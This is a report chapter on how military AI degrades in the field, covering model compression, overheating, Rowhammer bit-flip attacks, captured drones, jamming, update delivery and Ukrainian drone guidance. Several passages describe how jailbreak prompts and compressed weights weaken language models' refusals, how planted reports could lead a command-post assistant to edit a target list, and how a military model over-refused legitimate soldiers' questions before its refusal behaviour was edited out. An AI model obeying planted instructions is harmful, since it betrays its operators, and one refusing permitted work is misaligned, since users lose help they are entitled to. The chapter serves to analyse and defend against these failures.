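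Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that AI agents trained in an isolated test network were now operating under human supervision in the Army's part of the Pentagon network (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). None had strayed so far, he said, and his command planned to loosen their restrictions gradually. The agents' small roles and the human checks are sensible, and they resemble the limits on tools that have held up best in experiments. But a clean record in ordinary work is little evidence that the agents can resist an intruder who writes text to manipulate them, so each loosening should follow a red-team attack on the agents as well as a period of good behaviour.

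## Field hardware, damaged sensors and unfamiliar scenes

Developers train models in data centres, on large computers with steady power and mostly clean data. In the field, the models run on small computers that get hot, and their cameras have lenses that get dirty and film ground that may look nothing like the training images. Engineers make the first change before a drone takes off, by shrinking the model to fit the onboard computer.

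### How engineers shrink a model

The main method is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The software divides the weights into groups of, say, 64, and finds the smallest weight m and the largest weight M in each group. With b bits it can store 2ᵇ different values, so it spaces them evenly across the range with a step of

s = (M − m) / (2ᵇ − 1)

and replaces each weight w with the nearest one:

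ŵ = m + s × round((w − m) / s).

Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.4 to 0.4. With 8 bits, the allowed values are about 0.003 apart, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.0988. With 4 bits, there are 16 values about 0.053 apart, and 0.1 becomes 0.08. Each weight moves by at most half a step, but the network has millions or billions of these errors, and each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the one before. In return, a model with 20 billion weights shrinks from 40 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 11 at 4 bits, including the space for each group's m and s.

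Pruning removes weights. The simplest version sets every weight smaller than some threshold to zero and then retrains the rest to compensate. Scattered zeros save time only on a chip that can skip them, so engineers often remove whole filters instead. This speeds up the network on any chip but usually reduces accuracy more.

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, measured how quantisation affects the speed and accuracy of five sizes of YOLO12, a popular object detector. The 8-bit versions ran 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast as the 32-bit originals. The largest detector's mean average precision fell from 0.551 to 0.520, and the smallest one's from 0.405 to 0.333, so the model most likely to fit on a small drone lost the most accuracy. The 16-bit versions lost almost no accuracy, and on the desktop graphics card used in the test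 they were slightly faster than the 8-bit versions at every size. An 8-bit model can still be the better choice on a chip designed for 8-bit arithmetic, but engineers need to measure the gain on the drone's own computer.

### Compression and safety training

Compression can also change how a language model responds to harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. At full precision, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 prompts designed to get round its limits. Its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent, but also refused more harmless requests worded like attacks. But in a different test, where Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per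 cent at full precision. The 8-bit copies showed no significant change.

Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount in random patterns, and the effects averaged close to zero. The shift therefore depended on the particular rounding errors, and an engineer could not have predicted it from the number of bits.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found larger shifts in tests of 11 models compressed with two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In seven of the models, text quality held steady while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model. The largest models tested had about 7 billion weights, and larger ones may be less affected.

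Instructions planted in reports are the bigger worry in a command post, and neither study measured resistance to them. But developers build much of that resistance through the same kind of late training, so a test on the full-size model is weak evidence about the compressed one.

### EdgeRunner 20B

EdgeRunner 20B is a military language model that can run on a laptop with no network connection. The company EdgeRunner AI took gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, trained it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and compressed most of its weights to about 4 bits each. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *EdgeRunner 20B* that soldiers need such a model because an enemy can destroy the data centre or the link to it.

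EdgeRunner 20B answered 180 questions about infantry and other combat arms, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military subjects. Another language model graded the answers against official doctrine. The results were compared with those of GPT-5, then one of the best cloud models, at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B scored higher in three of the 12 comparisons and lower in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference.

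That is a good result for a laptop, but finding no significant difference does not show that the two models perform equally well. In one of the seven, on cyber operations, EdgeRunner's error rate was 39 per cent higher than GPT-5's, and the test had too few questions to tell whether the gap was real.

The tests covered knowledge of doctrine, but not hostile text in the documents the assistant searches or a laptop running hot in a vehicle. The company left refusals to later work, which came out five months later as *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). For that paper, US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they expected a model to refuse, and EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 per cent of them. Soldiers would see far fewer refusals in everyday use, because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused. Still,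 the same model had matched GPT-5 on most of the doctrine tests, and those results did not reveal the problem.

The company then looked for the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and edited the weights to suppress it. The edited model answered 69.5 per cent of the questions, up from 3.0 per cent, but did about 2 per cent worse on other military tasks. It is another version of the model and needs its own tests.

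### Heat and power

In a speed test by FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, the original gpt-oss-20b produced 95 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. At their assumed average answer length of 2,625 tokens, including the model's reasoning, an answer would take 28 seconds on the Pro and nearly two minutes on the Air. A short speed test doesn't show whether a laptop can sustain that speed.

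A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. When it gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, which is called throttling. The model still gives the same answers, but they arrive later. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels 0.67 metres between frames if its detector processes 30 frames a second, and 2 metres if the detector slows to 10.

The larger jump between frames can make a tracker lose the car. Many trackers match boxes from one frame to the next by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For a car of length L that moves a distance d along its own length, this overlap is (L − d)/(L + d). A car 4.5 metres long has an overlap of 74 per cent at 30 frames a second and 38 per cent at 10, so a tracker that requires 50 per cent would lose it at the lower rate. Software that predicts the car's motion can compensate while the car drives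 steadily, but it works much less well when the car brakes or turns.

Throttling can take a while to appear. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran an image-description model on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Throttling began after 14 to 17 minutes, so a ten-minute acceptance test would have missed it. Output eventually fell by about 24 per cent. The same board with a dedicated AI chip stayed about 30 degrees cooler and did not slow down. The study's Jetson, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and drones, did not get hotter than 65 °C.

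Hot weather leaves less margin before a computer throttles, and heavier loads increase the risk. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) describes an earlier trial of a larger Jetson in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C. The computer throttled under an artificial stress test but not while running an ordinary detector, which drew about half as much power. In *ThermE* (2026), the same type of computer ran a language model with 8 billion weights at 48 °C, and the model's responses slowed once throttling began. The processors also share their cooling, so a busy graphics chip heats the main processor, which may be flying the drone.

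Programs that share a computer compete for computing time. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), a drone's vision model produced 5.5 pose estimates a second when it had a Jetson computer to itself, and 4.7 when the flight controller ran on the same computer.

Power can fail in ways that a heavy load test doesn't reveal. Engineers preparing the spacecraft experiment in *Learning in Orbit* (2026) had tested their Jetson computer with continuous matrix multiplication, which used more power on average than the real program. But the computer shut down after running the real program for about 30 seconds, because the program drew brief spikes of current that the power supply couldn't deliver. The engineers fixed this by switching from the 20-watt mode to the slower 15-watt mode.

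Armed forces can borrow most from civilian industry on heat and power, which carmakers and phone makers have dealt with for decades. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, point out that civilian systems often have to be as dependable as military ones. They argue that civilian engineers have rarely had to test the same equipment with an adversary present. A hot chip behaves the same way in a taxi and a drone, so the civilian evidence applies fairly directly, provided the test lasts as long as the mission and runs the real software.

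### Flipped bits

Hardware can also change a model after it has loaded correctly. A common 16-bit format for weights has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F, and the value is

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, which can dominate the layer's output. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by at most 0.1 per cent.

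Cosmic rays cause some bit flips by knocking charge into or out of memory cells. The particles responsible are a few hundred times more common at airliner altitudes than at sea level, so this is a bigger problem for satellites and high-flying aircraft than for small drones. Most random flips do little harm, because only one bit in sixteen is dangerous.

An attacker can aim for bits that do more damage when flipped. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes flipping bits on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics processor for workstations, using Rowhammer. This technique opens one row of memory more than 12,000 times in about 22 milliseconds, until charge leaks from nearby cells. The researchers found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on five image classifiers. Two of the four were the highest exponent bit of a weight, and flipping one of these cut the accuracy of ResNet50,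 a standard classifier, from 80 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The other two were in the fraction part of a weight, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The attacker had to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, with error correction switched off. That isn't possible on a drone that runs only its own software, but it might be on a server that hosts applications from dozens of suppliers, as the Army's new command platform does, if the applications share a processor.

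Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, one byte for every 16 on these processors, so that it can repair one flipped bit in each block and detect two. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that switching it on reduced usable memory by about 6.5 per cent and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Error correction stopped their attack, and Nvidia recommended using it.

About a year after that advice, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that error correction doesn't reliably stop the attack. They produced roughly 100 to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the strongest earlier attack, depending on the card, which was enough to put two or three in the same 16-byte block. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average. They also showed that an ordinary user's program could take full control of the computer. Nvidia issued a security notice on August 21,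 according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Error correction is still worth having against radiation, because two accidental flips rarely hit the same block.

Compressed models are harder to ruin with one bit flip, since changing the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by only about half its range. But *DeepHammer* (2020) wrecked such models with between 2 and 24 carefully chosen flips. A flip may also do damage that is harder to spot than a collapse in accuracy. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) includes hardware faults among the disturbances that may weaken a language model's safety training. One precaution is to recompute the hash of the weights in memory every few seconds and reload the file if the hash has changed. Each check takes a fraction of a second for a 25-megabyte detector, but an intruder who controls the whole computer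 could disable it.

### What an enemy gains from a captured device

Armies often lose drones, so designers have to assume that the enemy will recover some intact. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in good condition, and in 2013 it broadcast video that it said came from the aircraft.

A captured drone holds the detector's settings as well as its weights. An engineer who learns that the software discards boxes scoring below 0.6 knows how far camouflage has to lower the score. The list of labels shows which vehicles the drone is meant to detect. The National Academies committee also warned of inversion attacks, which use a model's responses to reconstruct some of its training data.

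A captured laptop with a language model may be worth more for its documents than for its model, because an assistant that works without a network needs its own copy of the reports it searches. The model can also hold secrets, and training it to forget them doesn't reliably remove them. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that compressing a model can bring back as much as 83 per cent of the information that developers had trained it to forget.

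The usual way to protect a drone's model weights is to encrypt the storage and keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip. This works best when the drone is off, because a running drone has to hold its weights unencrypted in working memory. Memory chips also keep their contents for a short time after losing power. Halderman and colleagues showed in *Lest We Remember* (2008) that cooling the chips extends this time to minutes, long enough to recover encryption keys from a laptop.

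Designers also have to decide how the drone restarts after a power cut. If it unlocks itself, it may do the same for whoever finds it. If it needs a code from the operator, the finder gets nothing useful, but a half-second power failure in flight could end the mission.

If every drone has its own key, capturing one drone exposes only that key. But the whole fleet usually carries the same model weights, so whatever the enemy learns about them stays useful until every drone has a new model. That depends on getting updates to the field.

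### Dust, darkness, snow and new ground

The distribution of a model's training pictures is how often each kind of scene appears and with which correct answers. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters in use. Weather, damage and geography each change the distribution differently.

Dust and fog scatter light. If J is the brightness of a point in clear air and A is the brightness of the haze, a camera at distance d records

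J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

and β is larger in thicker dust. The contrast between a truck and the road shrinks by the factor t. If half of it survives at 500 metres, a quarter survives at one kilometre and a sixteenth at two. A detector that works well at short range in dust may therefore be useless at long range in the same dust.

At night a camera collects less light, so its images are noisier. A pixel that collects N photons has random noise of about √N, which is 1 per cent of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10 per cent for 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects, or the whole scene if the drone shakes. Dirt on the lens blocks the same part of every frame, so later frames don't show a tracker what the dirt hides unless the camera turns. Snow covers the edges and colours the model learned to use to recognise objects.

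A detector's alarms can become less reliable in a new region even if every image is sharp. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, as in a typical test set, 83 per cent of its alarms are correct. In a region where only one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, about 4 per cent are correct, even though the detector's error rates are unchanged.

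Researchers measure the effect of bad pictures with corruption error. They apply a corruption c, such as blur, at five levels of severity and compare the model's error rates with those of a reference model:

CE(c) = [ sum of the model's error rates over the five levels ] / [ sum of the reference model's error rates ].

If the reference model's error rates add up to 120 per cent and the new model's to 150 per cent, the corruption error is 150/120, or 125 per cent. The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over all the corruptions, usually 15. The score is relative, so a model can score well by beating a poor reference.

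Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, compared compressed image classifiers with uncompressed ones. On one set of small pictures, 31 of 45 compressed versions did as well as the original or better. Mean corruption error, measured relative to the original, ranged from 77 per cent for the best version to 202 per cent for the worst. The best version was also more accurate on clean pictures, at 93 per cent against the original's 88. Most of the methods included extra training, which may explain the improvement better than the compression does.

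Karimov and colleagues found that noise did by far the most damage to detectors. Fairly strong noise cut the largest uncompressed detector's score by 27 per cent and the smallest's by 59 per cent. Blur reduced their scores by 12 to 13 per cent, and low contrast and heavy image compression usually by less than 2 per cent. The 8-bit versions were generally more sensitive to noise, and tuning the 8-bit compression on degraded pictures consistently helped only the largest detector. These problems add up for a small drone. The smallest detector's score fell from 0.405 at full precision on clean pictures to about 0.235 after 8-bit compression in light noise.

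Those were everyday photographs with artificial damage. Evidence from satellite images suggests that location matters too. For the *WILDS* benchmark (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images from before 2013, then tested it on images from 2016 onwards. It got about 53 per cent right overall but only about 32 per cent in Africa, its worst region. Larger models have since raised both figures, but the gap remains. A commander in the worst region could have learned very little from the worldwide average about how well the model would work there.

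### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system that recognised an unfamiliar scene could warn its operator or hand over control. The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all labels j).

The software raises a warning if the highest probability is below a threshold. This catches many blurred or ambiguous pictures, but the formula only compares the model's existing labels. If a combine harvester scores 8 for "truck" and 2 for "tank", the model labels it a truck with 99.8 per cent confidence, because it has no label for "neither".

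A second method measures distance. The software takes the list of numbers h that the network computes just before its final answer, and compares it with the average μ for each label in training:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary, and a large D for every label means the input is unusual. This can detect the harvester only if the network has kept the information that makes it different. Training favors information that separates trucks from tanks, so the network may have discarded the rest.

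A third method trains a separate model to estimate how probable a picture is. But Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that such models could rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than the pictures of animals and vehicles they had been trained on. The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that AI models could not robustly detect inputs from outside their training distribution.

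False alarms are the other difficulty. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass. At 30 frames a second, the remaining 5 per cent would produce 5,400 false alarms an hour. To cut that to one an hour, the system must wrongly flag fewer than one frame in 100,000, and a threshold loose enough to achieve this lets many more unfamiliar scenes through.

Averaging over many frames helps detect slow changes, such as dirt building up on a lens. The software can average brightness, sharpness and confidence over ten minutes and compare the results with normal values. The number of detections is harder to interpret, because a sudden drop might mean that the camera is failing or that the enemy has moved its vehicles.

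### Why tolerating noise is not enough

Passing every test with dust, blur and noise gives little assurance that a detector will withstand an attack. Random noise with standard deviation σ on each of n values has a typical total size of σ√n, or 388σ for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If a classifier gives the right answer on 99 per cent of copies with this noise, the randomised-smoothing result of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that a majority vote over the copies is safe against any deliberate change up to 2.33σ in total size. That limit is about 167 times smaller than the noise the model tolerates.

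Adversarial examples work because an attacker with the gradient can choose changes whose effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. A tester could therefore try a million noisy copies of an input without finding the most harmful change.

Experiments also show that robustness to attack and robustness to natural corruption can change independently. Da Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which storing weights in fewer bits made image models more resistant to attacks but less resistant to natural corruption. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked models that interpret brain signals. One type of model kept only 22 to 24 per cent accuracy under attack whether they pruned half its weights, rounded them to 8 bits or left it uncompressed, although compression had preserved its ordinary accuracy. Brain signals are very different from drone video, but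 a test team would be unwise to assume that camera models behave differently. It needs separate trials in bad weather and against someone who is trying to make the detector fail.

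## Jammed, slow and broken networks

The example drone needs a radio link to its operator, and the command-post assistant needs a network to search its reports and, in some designs, to reach the model. A degraded network is one whose links are jammed, intermittent, slow or cut. Military documents often call this DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent or limited). Either system can fail on a degraded network even when its sensors, computer and model work correctly.

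### How a link degrades

In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels, which favours a jammer close to the target. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 250 metres from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives (10,000/250)², or 1,600, times as strong as the operator's. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

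Jamming can slow a link without cutting it. The most data a link can carry each second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the radio channel, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise, including the jamming. On a channel one megahertz wide, the limit is 6.7 megabits a second when the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, and 1 megabit when the two are equal. When the noise is ten times as strong, the limit is 0.14 megabits. The drone's operator would lose live video first, but might still receive the coordinates of its tracks.

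Interference also destroys some of the packets that software divides data into. If a link loses 2 per cent of packets and a video frame takes 50 of them, only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, of frames arrive whole. The assistant's software can resend lost packets, but this causes delay. Delay is a bigger problem for a drone pilot. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 to 60 metres.

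A complete break can be harder to notice than a slow link. Sofia and colleagues write that jamming, terrain or a satellite's orbit can cut a link for anything from seconds to hours, and that many common protocols then fail silently. The software keeps waiting for a reply while the shared map shows the last positions it received. Ten minutes after its last update, a vehicle that can drive at 10 metres a second could be anywhere in an area of 113 square kilometres. A simple remedy is to show the age of every position on the map.

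Transmitting also exposes the sender. A direction finder measures the angle from which a signal arrives, and two of them can locate the transmitter where their lines cross. An error of one degree shifts a line by about 175 metres at a range of 10 kilometres, which is close enough to start searching with a drone. Units therefore sometimes switch off working radios, and an assistant that needs the network then stops working.

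When links fail, headquarters can no longer monitor the AI. Suppose 60 of 100 drones keep their links and 54 of those succeed, while only 10 of the other 40 do. An analyst who counts only the flights that sent back data would report a success rate of 90 per cent, when the true rate is 64 per cent. Engineers would also learn the most about jamming from the missing flights.

### Where to run the model

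Designers can reduce these problems by moving some or all of the AI model onto the device.

| Design | Dependence it removes | Weakness it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model on a server | The device needs no powerful computer and holds no weights | A broken link stops every answer, and every question is a transmission |
| Model split between device and server | The device runs only part of the model and can keep raw pictures to itself | The model cannot finish a calculation without the link, and the two parts must be matching versions |
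| Fully local model | The device needs no link to produce an answer | Reports and security fixes grow old, and the enemy can capture the model |
| Local model with occasional synchronisation | The device needs only brief contact to get new data | Copies disagree between contacts, and an attacker can tamper with what they exchange |

A remote language model can work over a slow link, because a typed question is only a few kilobytes. Engineers can also fix the model once for all users and keep all its records in one place. Running a drone's detector remotely is much less practical, because the drone would have to send it a steady stream of pictures.

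Splitting a model may not save any bandwidth. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels might compress to 20 kilobytes. The first group of layers in the classifier ResNet50 turns that picture into 802,816 numbers, or about 800 kilobytes at one byte each. The output of the last group is still about 100 kilobytes, so engineers have to compress these numbers before sending them. Splitting a language model by layers makes delay worse, because every new token requires a round trip across the link. At half a second per round trip, a 500-token answer would add more than four minutes of delay, while a fully remote model would need only one round trip.

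A fully local model avoids these network problems, and the laptop model EdgeRunner 20B showed that the loss of ability on military questions can be small. Compression, capture and the age of the data remain problems. If an assistant loses contact at noon, its answers at six o'clock will be based on reports received by noon but will sound just as confident. Its screen should therefore show the time of its newest report.

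Devices can synchronise without a continuous connection. Sofia and colleagues describe networks in which each device stores a message and carries it until it meets another device that can take it further. In a related design, any device with a copy of the data can supply it, so a laptop could get the morning's reports from a passing vehicle. Sofia and colleagues list protecting such chains against a compromised device as an open problem.

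Disconnected headquarters can also make conflicting edits. One headquarters might remove a building from the target list because civilians have moved in, and an hour later another, still disconnected, might correct the building's coordinates. If the software keeps only the latest edit when the two reconnect, the building returns to the list. A safer rule would keep it off until an officer has reviewed both changes.

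Local models with occasional synchronisation suit both example systems best. A unit can still use a larger remote model when it has a good link, provided its staff also practise without the remote model.

### Getting a fix to the field

A model with 20 billion weights at four bits each contains 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 1 megabit a second takes about 22 hours, or about 74 hours if the link works only 30 per cent of the time.

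Those figures assume that the transfer resumes where it stopped. If it has to start again after every break, and breaks come at random after an average of τ hours of working time, a transfer of T hours needs on average

τ × (e^(T/τ) − 1)

hours of working time. With T = 22.2 and one break an hour, that is about half a million years. Engineers avoid this by cutting the file into blocks, each with its own hash, and sending again only the blocks that are missing or damaged.

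Fixes differ enormously in size. The figures below are for the same link, and the smaller ones will vary with when the breaks come.

| Fix | Assumed size | Link always working | Link working 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to switch off one tool | 10 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second of sending, after any wait for contact |
| Patched software library | 5 megabytes | 40 seconds | About 2 minutes |
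| New detector for the drone | 25 megabytes | About 3 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights for a language model) | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Whole language model | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 74 hours |

Ordinary software flaws are quick to patch once a device has a network connection. Fixing a weakness in the language model's behaviour, such as obeying instructions in a planted report, may require retraining that changes most of the model's weights. Until the new model arrives, the best response is to send a small command that stops the assistant from editing the target list. Developers have to build in support for that command before they deploy the system. An adapter would arrive sooner than a new model but would need its own tests.

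Downloading the model to 200 laptops one after another over a shared link would take 185 days. Broadcasting it once to all of them would take 22 hours, plus time to resend missing blocks. A courier may be faster still, since driving a 10-gigabyte memory stick to a unit three hours away is equivalent to a link of 7.4 megabits a second.

An enemy who has found a flaw can jam the link to delay the fix. If the enemy can also reach the update channel, they can send the device an old model with a genuine signature. A version counter that only goes up stops the device from accepting the old model, but the counter does not show whether a laptop that has been offline for a week is missing a newer version.

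### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming, unlike the false signals described earlier, leaves a satellite-navigation receiver with no position. A drone can estimate its movement from accelerometers, but a constant error of b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

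A camera can limit this drift by following features on the ground from frame to frame. CSIS reports that the American company Skydio's system for doing this first worked only below 30 metres, because too few features were visible higher up, and that the company later extended it to 300 metres. Errors still add up over a long flight, so some drones also compare the camera's view with stored satellite images. The software tries many possible positions, scores how well roads, rivers and contours match at each, and uses the best match to correct the drone's estimated position. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped long-range drones navigate this way when satellite signals are unreliable.

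CSIS describes such drones crossing a 60-kilometre-wide belt of Russian jammers on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. The drones no longer depend on satellites, but they need a clear view of the ground to match it to stored pictures. Cloud can block that view, and snow or shelling can change the ground so that it no longer resembles the pictures. An intruder who altered the pictures could also send a drone off course without transmitting anything.

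### Stop, return or continue

Designers must decide in advance what a machine does when it loses contact. Small commercial drones usually return to their launch point. That saves the drone, but it requires navigation signals that the enemy may also be jamming, and the route home can lead the enemy to the crew.

Stopping is the traditional choice in safety engineering, but it suits a ground vehicle better than a drone in the air, and a stationary vehicle is easy to capture. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes more than a dozen drone boats that automatically went idle during an incident in May 2025 because they were not following instructions. Anduril, which makes their software, said a software fault left several boats needing a tow to shore. The incident was not reported as a case of jamming,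 but it shows that vehicles that stop may have to be recovered.

Sofia and colleagues argue that armed forces often need degraded systems to keep operating, because inaction can itself make a mission fail. If a drone always aborts its mission when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a cheap jammer. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance system, VGI-9, whose "cruise control" holds altitude, speed and direction so that the drone can fly through a jammed area. At 25 metres a second, a drone would cross a jammed circle 600 metres wide in 24 seconds.

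The objection to continuing is that nobody can call off a mistake. Let q be the chance that an operator still in contact would have cancelled the strike, B the value of a correct strike and C the harm of a wrong one. Continuing is better than giving up if

(1 − q) × B > q × C.

Suppose that each minute there is a 1 per cent chance that a reason to cancel arises, such as a bus driving up. After ten minutes, the chance that one has arisen (q) is about 10 per cent, and continuing is justified only if a wrong strike does less than about nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. After an hour, q is 45 per cent and the limit falls to 1.2 times. Finishing a dive at a confirmed target is therefore much easier to defend than searching for an hour without contact.

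The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons similarly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not attack targets after losing contact unless an authorised operator had already selected them. Sofia and colleagues want fallback behaviour to be bounded and cautious, and the operator to regain control as soon as contact resumes. For the example drone, a sensible rule would be to finish an attack the operator has already confirmed, within a short time limit and a fixed area, and otherwise to keep observing or return home. The enemy will learn any fixed rule and may jam the link to trigger it, so crews should not rely on the drone's behaviour staying secret.

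### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has produced the most field evidence on how AI copes with jamming. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

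The usual remedy is a small computer that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and flips a switch. One program then tracks the target while another flies the drone towards it. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition has an average range of 1 kilometre in combat, so a drone can lock on well outside a portable jammer's 300-metre radius and no longer needs the link. In its summary, CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Elsewhere it puts the success rate without such guidance at 10 to 15 per cent for most missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots, so the best crews gain much less.

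Makers' and users' claims about AI guidance vary widely. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that one guidance module, TFL-1, hit its target in all ten trial launches. A module with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would do the same about 5 per cent of the time. In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), the commander of one Ukrainian drone unit called his tests of AI guidance "quite inconclusive". He said the target had to stand out clearly from its background, and he thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 per cent. But a pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said a recent strike at 20 kilometres would have been impossible without such help.

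Some of the disagreement may come from what people count. The probability that a launched drone hits is

P(hit) = P(reaches lock-on range) × P(hits after locking on).

Euromaidan Press cites an estimate that jamming brings down at least half of these drones before they reach the target. If half never got close enough to lock on and 80 per cent of the rest hit, the hit rate would be 80 per cent per lock but 40 per cent per launch. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which the same crews attacked the same targets with and without guidance.

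The evidence still supports the claim that onboard guidance helps against jamming, because the mechanism is clear and Ukraine is buying large numbers of drones that have it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kyiv wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 per cent. Findings go out of date quickly. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reported in December that Russian guided bombs had become significantly more accurate during the year despite Ukrainian jamming. In September, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still said that AI could not fully replace the operator. But according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia now has some designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and it attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on December 2.

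A system's ability to withstand jamming is weak evidence that it can withstand a cyber attack, because jamming drowns a signal in noise while an intruder changes what the software does. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers build on open-source software and retrain small models often, sometimes with pictures from social media. Retraining helps them keep up with new camouflage, but these practices also give attackers chances to tamper with the training data or the code. Encrypting the finished software makes it harder to copy but doesn't protect against training data that was already bad.

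### Western drones and their makers' replies

Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, according to DroneXL (2025). Four people told Reuters that the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One source said in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt a flight plan. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anduril's Altius drones also proved vulnerable to jamming and left the battlefield.

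In Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company accepts that both drones struggled early in the war, but says that its redesigned Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic-warfare tests. Britain announced a contract for more Altius drones in March 2025, and its defence ministry said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Two Altius drones crashed in Florida that November, and Anduril blamed a rotor for a Ghost X crash in Germany. These crashes are evidence about reliability, but neither report attributes them to jamming.

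The German company Helsing's HX-2 attack drone has a more disputed record. Kyiv Post, citing Bloomberg, reports that only 25 per cent of the drones launched in frontline tests, according to a German defence ministry presentation of November 2025. The drones also lacked the parts needed for AI guidance, so those flights could not have tested it. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw* (2026), three sources say that jamming repeatedly cut the drones' links to their operators. Helsing rejected many of the findings and said it was confident in the drone's performance under electronic warfare. The ministry said that its management had not approved the presentation.

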